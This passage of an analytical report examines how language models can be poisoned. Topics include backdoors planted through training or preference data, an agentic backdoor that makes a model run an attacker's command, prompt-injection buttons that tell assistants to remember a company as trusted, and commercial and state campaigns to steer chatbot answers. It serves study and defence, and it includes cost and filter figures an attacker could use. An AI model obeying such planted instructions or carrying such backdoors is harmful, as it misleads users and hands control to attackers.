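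The figure of 212 comparisons is a poor guide to what an outsider could do, because the researchers needed the whole dataset and a copy of the target model already trained on it to find them. An outsider also couldn't easily find them by practising on a different model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their most influential comparisons, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either.

Attacks without a trigger required far more corrupted data. To make a model more harmful in general, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to corrupt 25% of the comparisons, or more than 10,000, to match the effect of corrupting 50% at random. This makes poisoning a chatbot harder for most people who might want to do it, because a trigger is useful only to somebody who can get it into the conversation. A hotel chain, for example, wants the model to recommend its hotels to people who have never heard of a trigger,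 so its trigger would have to be something travellers already type, such as the name of a city.

### A fixed number or a fixed share?

In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments on financial news, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Adding thousands of honest ones made surprisingly little difference. If this held generally, having a lot of data would do little to protect a large company.

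The best evidence that shifting a model's weights might take little effort comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained some ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

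Poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the small model's training text and only 0.00016% of the large one's. If success depended on that share, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

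In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for reinforcement learning in which software checks whether the model has solved a maths problem or written working code. About 200 poisoned problems planted a backdoor in models with 3 to 14 billion weights. In the largest model, poisoning raised the rate of harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger from 10% to between 60% and 64%, depending on the task. Guo and colleagues say that 200 problems are enough regardless of the size of the dataset, but their three datasets had only 8,000 to 13,000 problems, a much narrower test than Souly and colleagues ran. The attacker in Guo and colleagues' study also supplies complete training problems, which an ordinary user can't do.

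There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a fixed number is always enough. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite an earlier proof that an attacker who adds preference pairs needs a number that grows in proportion to the honest dataset. They themselves study an attacker who reverses existing preferences. For a simplified kind of model trained with DPO, they prove that the number of reversals $k$ needed to reach the attacker's target exactly must satisfy

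$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

If a model already behaved exactly as the attacker wants, each honest comparison would push its weights in some direction. The vector $g$ is the sum of these pushes, plus a small term for staying near the original model. An attacker has to cancel this total push, which has length $\lVert g\rVert$, and each reversed preference can cancel at most $2\beta$.

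The formula suggests how both findings could be right. Doubling a million honest comparisons roughly doubles $\lVert g\rVert$, and therefore the attacker's work, if they all contradict the attacker's claim, but it hardly changes $\lVert g\rVert$ if they have nothing to do with the claim. In the Souly experiments, no honest document showed what should follow the trigger phrase, so no honest data opposed the attack. Commercial models are far larger than any in these studies, and the simplified theory may not carry over to them. It is still reasonable to expect that a few hundred examples might be enough to say something new about an obscure mattress company, whereas a false claim about vaccines would have to outweigh everything honest users and writers have contributed on the subject.

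### Poison that has to survive later training

Poisoned web text may also lose its effect when the developer later trains the model to be a helpful assistant, on data the attacker can't reach. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive this training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German.

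Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data survive later training in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chat assistants. Three of the four attacks they tried still worked after this later training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and another made it repeat confidential instructions. The third had no trigger and made the model favor one product over its rival, or a false claim, such as California being larger than Texas.

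The fourth attack was a jailbreak, meant to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It failed because the models hadn't learned the behaviour in the first place, not because safety training removed it. When they saw the trigger after a harmful request, they tended to ramble instead of giving a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models need more poisoned data to learn to answer harmful questions coherently than to learn to produce gibberish. Consistent with this, the gibberish attack survived with a hundredth of the poisoned data, 0.001%.

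Even 0.1% is a lot of text, a billion tokens for every trillion in the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison that much through Wikipedia alone, by editing articles just before the regular snapshots that developers download. They cite a 2024 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that this could poison at least 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the training data that Zhang and colleagues used. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer public training set, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. The comparison is rough because this figure counts documents rather than tokens, but a single source is unlikely to supply 0.1% of a dataset like that.

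*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more ambitious attack. The researchers poisoned some of the original training text for models that operate a computer by typing commands, aiming to make the finished model run a command that would give an attacker control of the machine. The developer's later training was clean and included reinforcement learning. When 0.1% of the original text was poisoned and the trigger was a company's name in an ordinary file path, a model with 4 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

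Success with the file path rose with model size, from 13% at 0.6 billion weights to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but three results from models with fewer than 5 billion weights are limited evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

These results also qualify Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough. At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues were using about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500 for the rare-string trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That might satisfy an attacker who needs to compromise only one machine, but Souly and colleagues got a far more reliable result with a tenth as many documents. Success also depends on how skillfully the poisoned documents are written. With the file-path trigger and the same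 poisoning budget, writing them differently lowered the success rate from 92.7% to 3.2%.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for a seller in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and measured how often the model gave the favoured brand's version of a sentence a higher probability. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this rate by 19 percentage points in a model with 1.3 billion weights, but only 2.6 points remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points.

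Larger models lost the brand preference but kept the backdoor. This may be because chat training teaches a model to answer many questions, including comparisons, but never includes the attacker's trigger. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that product preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion weights with the same share of poisoned data. The two teams used different data for the later training, and nobody has yet shown which result is closer to what happens at a large company.

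Even if a developer discovers the problem, removing it can be difficult. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers poisoned the reasoning of a model with 3 billion weights and then trained it on 10,000 clean preference examples. The attack still worked more than half the time, and the model had become worse at its ordinary tasks.

### How much poisoned text gets through the filters

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much of an attacker's text would reach the training data. They considered somebody who posts automated comments on other people's web pages, and took their figures from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into saved copies. The probability that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

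$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments on those pages, and 5.5% of those then passed filters for spam-like features, language and quality. At the resulting success rate of about 0.13% per attempt, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset takes about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated tools.

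Most of those attempts would be on pages without a comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments, if every site accepted the comment and left it up. Many sites would not, because some require a login and others delete spam.

But 250 such pages would probably have no effect. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the Souly experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of claims meant to change the model's beliefs. Rewriting can therefore destroy the gibberish attack that needs only 250 documents. Brand claims are more likely to survive it, though they may fade later.

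Some datasets are much easier to reach. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about $60. The collection consists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy lapsed addresses and put new content there. That price applies to datasets that publish their addresses, and is a poor guide to the cost of poisoning a company's private store of user conversations.

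### What an outsider has to pay for or guess

A few hundred ratings cost almost nothing to write. But an outsider has other costs and uncertainties, most of which the experiments leave out.

1. Accounts. One account could submit 200 ratings, but they would all come from the same place and say much the same thing. Online shops and streaming services have dealt with this for years, because people register fake users to push a product up the recommendations. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a defence that asks a language model to judge which users look fraudulent and gives them less weight in training. An attacker has to spread the work over more accounts and make each one behave like a real customer, which takes more labour than the ratings themselves.

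2. Unknown data selection. Suppose an attacker needs $n$ examples in the training data, each submission has a probability $q$ of being used, and the company accepts at most $k$ submissions from any one account. The attacker then needs $n/q$ submissions and $n/(qk)$ accounts. With $n=200$, $q=1\%$ and $k=20$, that comes to 20,000 ratings from 1,000 accounts. The values of $q$ and $k$ are invented for illustration, and an attacker would have to invent them too. If the true $q$ were 0.1%, the same effort would deliver 20 examples instead of 200 and would probably achieve nothing.

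3. Large, noisy batches. In the most diluted test by Hillel and colleagues, 1% of the examples were poisoned. A company that trains on a million ratings would dilute the same hundred examples a hundred times further. The fixed-number results suggest that this might not matter for an obscure claim, but nobody has tested it with ratings at that scale. Nor did any of these experiments retrain a model repeatedly on new data from its users, as Cursor does every few hours, so they don't show how quickly honest users would undo the effect.

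4. Filters and tests before release. A developer can look for poison before training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the preference pairs with the greatest impact on training, or giving them less weight. This should hurt most the attacker who has carefully chosen 212 influential comparisons. Other filters may miss them, however: Pathmanathan and colleagues found that existing methods for spotting unusual data failed to catch their poison. Testing the finished model is no more reliable. In the studies by Hillel, Zhang and Hu and their colleagues, poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general tests, so a developer would have to test for the particular behaviour. That is difficult with a secret trigger. A model that praises one hotel chain to everybody is easier to catch, because any tester who asks about hotels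 can see it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own models to learn what gets through.

5. No way to confirm success. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that many studies assume the attacker knows how the victim will train the model. This lets researchers try an attack, see how it performs and improve it. An outsider can practise on a freely available model, but has to guess how closely it resembles the real one. After a release, measuring a change is fairly cheap. To detect a rise from 34% to 40% in how often a model repeats a claim, somebody would need to put about a thousand questions to the old version and a thousand to the new one. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the attack had caused the rise, and an attacker who sees no change can't tell whether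 they needed more ratings or whether the company threw all of them away.

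## Would companies and marketing agencies try to change what models recommend?

Companies already pay agencies to get their products into AI assistants' answers. This practice, called generative engine optimization (GEO), involves shaping web content so that AI systems cite or recommend a particular brand, page or claim. Because the agencies change the web pages an assistant reads rather than its weights, they can often check the result the same day. They are also the most likely commercial poisoners, because they already have the clients, writers and accounts.

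### What a place in an answer is worth

People who ask an assistant which phone to buy get a few names instead of the pages of links a web search returns. The head of a Chinese company that runs GEO software told the state broadcaster CCTV that phone brands are competing for five places in an answer, ten at most (CCTV's text appears in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒*). A brand that spends over 100 million yuan a year on advertising can easily spend a few million on AI answers.

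*Position*, a 2026 paper by Wen, Zhang and colleagues on the risks of generative engine optimization (GEO), cites a Salesforce survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, 39% of whom used AI to find products or for related tasks. A recommendation planted in an AI's answer carries no advertising label, so it looks like advice.

The break-even condition for spam needs only a small change. A GEO campaign pays if

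$$N\,p\,m > F$$

where $N$ is the number of extra answers that name the brand, $p$ is the share of them that end in a sale, $m$ is the profit on a sale and $F$ is the agency's fee. Suppose the fee is 50,000 yuan a quarter, each sale earns 100 yuan and 2% of the extra answers lead to one. The client then needs 25,000 extra appearances a quarter. With a 3,600-yuan software subscription instead of an agency, 1,800 would do. Both fees are real prices from the Chinese market, but the profit and the 2% are invented. Clients mostly have to guess the 2% too, because agencies measure appearances rather than sales.

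### How an agency works

Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) includes a description of a typical job by Wang Dingtao, who works for a digital-media industry alliance in Beijing.

1. The agency and the client decide which assistants to target and which questions matter. Some questions name the brand, and others are the sort a shopper would ask, such as which blood-pressure monitor to buy.
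2. The agency collects the client's product details, press releases and website text, and plans articles around them.
3. It publishes the articles. One agency told the newspaper that it uses paid news sites, which assistants tend to trust more, and accounts on content platforms, which are cheaper and accept material that news sites turn down.
4. It asks the assistants the same questions before and after. If the brand was missing before and now appears with the intended description, the agency counts the job as delivered.

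Wen and colleagues describe much the same routine at Western firms such as Profound, AirOps and Goodie, and split it into two tasks. The agency first writes text $b$ that resembles as many likely questions as possible, so that the assistant's search will find it:

$$\max_b\ \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Pi(t)}\big[\mathrm{Sim}(q,b)\big]$$

It then writes text $c$ that improves the product's position once the assistant is reading the page:

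$$\max_c\ \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Pi(t)}\big[U(q,t;C(q))\big]$$

Here $t$ is the product, $q$ is drawn from the questions people ask about it, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how closely a text matches a question. $C(q)$ is the set of pages the assistant reads before answering, and $U$ is the change in how prominently the answer features the product. In both tasks, the agency can't change the model's weights, so it competes to influence what the model reads.

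The before-and-after test gives agencies a result to bill for, since a client can type in the question and see the brand. But it is a poor test of whether the articles had any effect. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eight assistants each of 14 shopping questions three times. In 29% of cases, the brand the researchers were tracking appeared in some of the three answers but not others. A brand can therefore be missing before the articles are published and present afterwards by chance, and a dishonest agency could keep asking until it appears.

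### Hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some companies have tried to manipulate assistants' memory instead of web pages. In February 2026 Microsoft described a technique it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If the assistant follows this instruction, it saves a note that can influence its later answers to that user. This is a kind of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a model in text it will read.

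Microsoft's security researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and marketing. Most of the examples Microsoft published are instructions to the assistant to treat the company as an authority on some subject. The most aggressive ones put whole passages of advertising into the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimization, is the practice of getting pages to rank well in search results.

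All of this is evidence only of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the note, or whether anybody bought anything as a result. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported tricks no longer worked on Copilot. The study also doesn't show any effect on weights.

The most informative finding is that all 31 companies were, as Microsoft says, real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. One sold security products. These reputable firms took part even though the spam trade had suggested that such firms would stay away. But installing a free plug-in that promises more visibility is a much smaller step than running a thousand fake accounts, and some of the companies may not have thought of it as an attack.

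The buttons could also change a model's weights by accident. Each click sends the company's sentence from a real customer's account, and if that customer shares their chats for training, the sentence may end up in the training data. The company then wouldn't need to make fake accounts look real. But it doesn't control the rating or the model's reply, so a later model might learn only how to respond to requests of this kind. Microsoft's study didn't examine whether the buttons affect training.

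### The wristband that did not exist

China's best-known case began as a demonstration on CCTV's annual consumer-rights programme, which devoted part of its 15 March 2026 broadcast to GEO. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The software wrote more than ten articles about the wristband, with made-up customer reviews and scores, and posted two of them through accounts he had set up beforehand. Two hours later he asked an AI assistant about the Apollo-9. It repeated the invented features and drew on an article posted that morning.

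That first test was easy because there were no honest pages about the product to compete with. In the harder second test, the insider published 11 articles over three days: eight "expert" reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. He then asked for smart health wristband recommendations without naming a product, and two assistants put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

Since the wristband didn't exist, the recommendation must have come from the articles. That makes the demonstration better evidence of cause and effect than most of what agencies offer their clients. The success rate is unknown because CCTV doesn't report how many assistants the insider tried or how often he asked.

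The speed shows that the trick worked through retrieval, since no developer retrains a general chatbot on new articles within hours. Later events also fit retrieval. According to the blogger aritang, somebody on the Chinese video site Bilibili repeated the trick the next day with a different fake product, while assistants began to describe the Apollo-9 as the fake from the programme, because news coverage had become the main source on it. Similar tricks have worked on Western assistants. ChatGPT recommended a deodorant brand that a researcher had invented, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026). Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a reporter whose fake ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists reached Google's AI answers within a day. Schneier's title is misleading, because the ranking almost certainly reached those answers through retrieval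 too, rather than through training data.

CCTV's reporters also interviewed people who sell these services. One agency head claimed that he had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get any of them into the top three on any assistant. He said the assistants change every week, so the agency has to keep publishing. That may well be true, but he also has a financial interest in saying it because he sells a continuing service.

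### What the authorities did, and what the agencies did next

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, responded quickly, beginning a four-month campaign against misuse of AI in April. The notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists "AI data poisoning" among its targets and counts malicious GEO marketing as one form of it, along with tampering with training data and forging authoritative data. It also targets people who sell poisoning tools and tutorials, and criticises assistants that don't cross-check their sources or link to them. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) notes that the China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu started work on their own standards and enforcement.

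By September the authorities had removed or penalised over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). Those totals cover everything from violent videos to impersonation, so they are little help in estimating how much GEO the campaign stopped.

The trade continued. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the programme had made more people aware of it, and that agencies had changed how they described their services. They used to offer to influence models' answers or get a product recommended, but were now more likely to sell "source management", "cross-model monitoring" or more accurate "brand cognition" in the leading models. Wang Dingtao said clients had become clearer about wanting the AI to mention them favourably and keep doing so.

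Many of the most eager buyers are small or new brands. Wang said that second-tier companies can't afford advertising on the big platforms, and that assistants rarely mention them unprompted because so little has been written about them. He also named health products, physiotherapy devices, functional appliances and cosmetics, which have high margins and loose industry standards. One obscure liquor brand scored itself above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of the most famous Chinese spirits, in articles it placed on small websites. Several assistants then listed it among the country's ten best.

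Tang and colleagues measured the same period from outside. The number of accounts posting paid articles each month did not fall after the programme, but the articles changed. In December 2025, half of the promotional articles on the Bilibili accounts they followed most closely had a ranking in the title. By September 2026, 18% did, while the share with a title phrased as a shopper's question had risen from 14% to 22%. A bicycle brand's campaign changed within days in early September, around the time the regulator published a bulletin on GEO. Most of its new articles dropped the rankings, and many included a warning that rankings and AI answers were misleading before presenting the brand's "real" standing. The researchers can't tell whether this was evasion or a change in what clients were buying.

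### How big the trade is, and how well it works

China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media, cites prices from the news site Sixth Tone for GEO services on Taobao and JD.com, two large Chinese shopping sites. Caixin Global (2026) interviewed an executive at a leading GEO firm about work for listed companies. These companies meet with their PR firms and GEO vendors before an earnings release to shape the answers investors get from AI assistants.

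| Service | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing one article on a website | Tens of yuan | Huanqiu |
| Three months of a GEO service from a shopping site | 3,600–32,800 yuan (about $520–4,765) | China Media Project |
| Three months of shaping answers about a company's earnings | About 50,000 yuan | Caixin Global |

At those rates the 11 Apollo-9 articles would have cost less than 1,100 yuan, or about $160, to publish through paid websites.

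Estimates of the whole market are less reliable. Analysys' *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), from a Chinese market-research firm, puts China's GEO market at 250 million yuan in 2025 and forecasts 3 billion in 2026 and 9 billion in 2027. At 50,000 yuan a quarter, the 2025 figure would mean about 1,250 year-round clients, which seems plausible, since Tang and colleagues found 320 lesser-known clients in a single network. The 2026 forecast would require 15,000 clients. It deserves some scepticism, because Analysys made it in January, two months before the programme, and also advises companies on choosing a GEO vendor.

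Tang and colleagues provide the best independent measurement. They paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a company they had invented, then looked at which other brands the same accounts were promoting. Searching for those brands led them to more accounts, which led to more brands, and so on. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with other accounts, or posted about a client on almost the same day as at least two other accounts. In a sample they checked by hand, about 92% of the accounts that met this rule did belong to the network.

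They found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 they analysed had published 466,357 apparent promotions. The promotion count depends heavily on automatic labelling, because only 11% of the articles named an identified client in the title. The accounts often posed as news outlets or experts, but the median one on Bilibili had nine followers, so human readers were probably not the main audience.

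Among the network's lesser-known clients, 96% of the promotions were for ordinary commerce, including consumer goods (36%), health products (17%), financial services (14%), beauty products and education. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found that at most a fifth of it promoted ordinary commerce, while most of the rest promoted gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. Together with Microsoft's 31 companies, this is fairly strong evidence that GEO has more respectable clients than email spam had. GEO also seems to depend less on a few top promoters than pharmacy spam did, since the busiest 6% or so of the accounts carried only 27.5% of the promotions. However, one operator can run many accounts, so there may be fewer people behind the network than there appear to be.

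Clients with at least 50 promotions had a median longest campaign of 196 days. For the bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles in just over two years. Many described a "one king and four queens" hierarchy of bicycle makers, with the client as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road bikes, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

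Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages cited by nine assistants came from the network. The lower estimate counts only pages by accounts the researchers had identified, and the upper one includes any page that names the client, even honest coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited the network most, largely through Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao.

The assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading brand in each category. Tang and colleagues had no way to find out how often the assistants would have named these little-known brands without a campaign. In five categories the client appeared in at least 79% of answers, but in four others, including cat food and air conditioners, it appeared in 17% or fewer. Clients with more articles in the past year were no more likely to appear. Perhaps a few articles produce most of the effect, as they did for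 the Apollo-9, and the rest are wasted. Or the answers may depend mainly on something other than the campaigns. Either way, clients are probably buying more articles than they need.

These results make some of the trade's promises hard to believe. The executive who spoke to Caixin Global said vendors guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask about a company's earnings will get the tailored version. It may be easier to dominate the answers about one small company's accounts, because few other people write about them, but Tang and colleagues found no evidence that an agency can reliably get such results for consumer products. When they asked the assistants which GEO vendors were good, though, 21 of 25 answers recommended one that advertised through the network.

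### Where publicity becomes deception

A company that puts accurate product tests on its website, in a form that assistants can easily read, is doing GEO too. Wen and colleagues treat benign and malicious GEO as the same optimization under different constraints, which is useful because you can't tell them apart by technique alone.

Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that the test is whether the information is untrue. False praise is then as bad as a false attack, and an invented "top ten" fails even if the product is decent. This test is easy to apply to the Apollo-9, but it would clear a mattress company that pays 200 accounts to pose as independent reviewers and say accurate things about its mattress. Readers would still be misled about how many people had reached that opinion. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable as advertising, so Tang and colleagues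 count an unlabelled paid article as covert advertising even when it is accurate. Ge takes a similar view in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) and proposes judging GEO on truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality.

China's market regulator has targeted rankings in particular. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*, explain guidance from 3 June on advertisements that cite outside data. Under the guidance, a company can't defend a claim to be "first" or "best" if the claim covers an area smaller than a province, or a product category narrower than those in official industry classifications. This should make it harder for a company to invent a tiny category and rank first in it. However, an official can use the rule against a GEO article only after recognising the article as an advertisement.

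### Attacks on rivals

GEO can push a competitor down as well as a client up. In Wen and colleagues' formulation, the agency only has to minimise $U$ instead of maximising it. There is some demand for this. The software seller who spoke to CCTV said a company unable to raise its own position could still plant something against a competitor, and agreed when the reporter called this smearing. He also said every business poisons the assistants while hoping the others won't. Caixin Global's executive said the same tools were useful for suppressing bad coverage and planting damaging information about competitors.

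Both accounts come from people in the trade, and neither names a victim. *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* (Wang, 2026) reports a statement from the Ministry of State Security that mentions malicious comparisons between products, but the statement gives no case either. Agencies probably offer smears, and some clients probably buy them. How often this happens and whether the smears work are still unknown.

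Smearing a competitor is a worse investment than self-promotion in most markets. If an assistant lists ten phones and a smear removes one, any other brand can take its place. The attacker benefits most when the market has only two serious sellers or when it is next in line for the list. The attacker also runs a legal risk, since competition law covers malicious attacks on a business's reputation and the victim has a strong reason to investigate.

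True criticism seems to be much harder to counter. Tang and colleagues asked assistants whether a stock-advice company with a regulatory penalty was reliable. The network had published articles defending its clients, but 19 of 25 answers still mentioned the penalty. A company can therefore hurt a rival more by finding a real scandal than by making one up.

### Is GEO just search optimization?

Many people in the search business think GEO is an old service with a new name. Google agrees, and its documentation describes optimizing for AI search as "still SEO". According to The Decoder, Google's AI features expand a question into several searches and run them through the same ranking systems as ordinary Google Search, so a page that does badly there won't appear in the AI answer either. Search Engine Journal reports that Google also lists some popular GEO tactics as unnecessary, such as adding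 an llms.txt file that describes a website for AI systems. Wang Sheng of People's Daily Online told Beijing Youth Daily that he thinks the Chinese GEO trade also still mostly follows the SEO-era habit of posting favourable content across the web.

Google's spam policies also forbid attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. An update on 15 May 2026 made this explicit, though PPC Land points out that it only applied existing rules to a newer product. The ban is harder to enforce because, as Search Engine Journal notes, an outsider can plant a recommendation in a comment on someone else's honest page.

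This view is mostly right about the methods, but Google can speak only for its own search engine. In Tang and colleagues' first test, 27% of Wenxin's citations came from Baijiahao, while none of ChatGPT's did. A firm that ranks well on Google may therefore do badly elsewhere. The networks have also adapted to assistants. Rankings and buying guides rose from 16% of promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants gained web search. The memory trick has no real counterpart in SEO, because a search engine doesn't take instructions from a button on a shop's website.

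If GEO is mainly SEO, agencies are less likely to try to change models' weights. Their staff would be good at writing pages and getting search systems to find them, which is little help in influencing an AI company's preference feedback.

### Would the agencies move to the weights?

A marketing agency that wanted to change what models recommend would already have clients who are used to paying for AI visibility, people who can run thousands of accounts, and scripts that ask assistants the same questions every week. With web search and memory switched off, those scripts would measure what a model recommends from its weights alone.

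Agencies would find it harder to charge for poisoning ratings than for GEO. A GEO client can see a result within days and cancel if there isn't one, while a client for poisoned ratings would have to pay up front for an effect that nobody could trace to the agency. The agencies' present business also depends on results that fade, and a brand preference that lasted in the model's weights would give the client less reason to keep paying.

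Nearly all documented commercial activity targets retrieval or memory. The Cyberspace Administration's notice mentions tampering with training data, and the Ministry of State Security describes backdoors in weights that promote a product when a user mentions a certain category, but neither gives an example of a company doing either. The ministry's warning is also partly political, since the China Media Project shows that Chinese officials had been linking AI poisoning to "hostile forces" for months before the programme. Caixin Global cites the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues as a sign of the danger, but planting gibberish in training data is very different from getting a skin cream into a search-based answer.

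The agencies may nevertheless be changing models' weights without trying to, because they publish their articles on public platforms and developers train on public web pages. The bicycle brand's campaign produced 1,185 articles, and hardly anyone else has reason to write about one king and four queens, so little honest text would contradict the claim. Duplicate removal and quality filters would remove many of the articles, and experiments on brand preferences have given conflicting results on whether such an effect survives later training. Nobody has tested for the effect in this case, since Tang and colleagues used only assistants with web search. Asking the same models about bicycle brands with search turned off would take little effort and would help show whether the campaign had changed their weights.

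If agencies could change a model's weights, they would certainly advertise it, so the first service that claims to do this will probably sell the same articles as before under a new description and at a higher price. Some sellers already talk about "feeding" models without distinguishing retrieval from training, and few clients could tell the difference.

Agencies would make a more deliberate attempt to influence what models learn only if the easier route, posting content for chatbots to cite, were closed. DeepSeek has partly closed it. According to an official at the China Advertising Association, DeepSeek gives most weight to government sites, registered company sites and central media, and treats accounts without a news licence as high-risk. In Tang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek cited the network least and named its clients least often, though it still named them in 36% of answers. Agencies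 that lose their cheap accounts can buy space on news sites, as some already do. This costs more but still gets results the same week. Most agencies would probably try it well before rating chatbot answers in bulk.

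## Would governments and political campaigns try to change what models say?

Governments are already paying to influence chatbots' answers. Israel has hired a firm whose contract lists "GPT conversations" as a target, and a pro-Russian network publishes millions of articles that hardly anyone reads. The methods resemble those of marketing agencies, but a government doesn't have to make a sale, so it can tolerate costs and delays that would ruin a seller.

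### What a changed opinion is worth

A government's version of the break-even condition is

$$N\,a\,s\,v > F$$

where $N$ is the number of people who ask about a topic, $a$ is the share of them who get a changed answer, $s$ is the share of those who change their minds because of it, $v$ is the value the government puts on one changed mind, and $F$ is the cost.

Suppose 2.5 million people ask a chatbot about a war, 10% get an answer slanted by a campaign, and one in fifty of those changes their mind. The campaign has then won over 5,000 people. If it cost $9 million, which is what Israel had paid its contractor by April 2026, that is $1,800 per person. Of these inputs, only the $9 million is real. Few shops could afford to spend $1,800 per customer, but a government might think it cheap if those opinions affected arms sales or a peace deal. Nobody can audit the value of a changed opinion ($v$),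 so officials can keep a campaign going for years even if it costs more than it is worth.

Changing a model's weights is attractive because it could raise $a$. If all 2.5 million people got the slanted answer, the price would fall to $180 each.

Experiments provide good evidence that $s$ is above zero. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had 299 Americans discuss political questions with a model instructed to lean left, lean right or stay neutral. People tended to move towards the model's side, even when that side conflicted with their own party. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue openly for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a model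 arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around 10 points.

Those results probably overstate the effect a poisoned chatbot would have. The researchers gave the models their slant directly and recruited people to talk about politics, while most people use chatbots for other things. A poisoned model would also have to keep its slant through the developer's other training. But an election can be decided by less than a percentage point, so even a much weaker effect could matter if it reached enough voters.

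### The Pravda network

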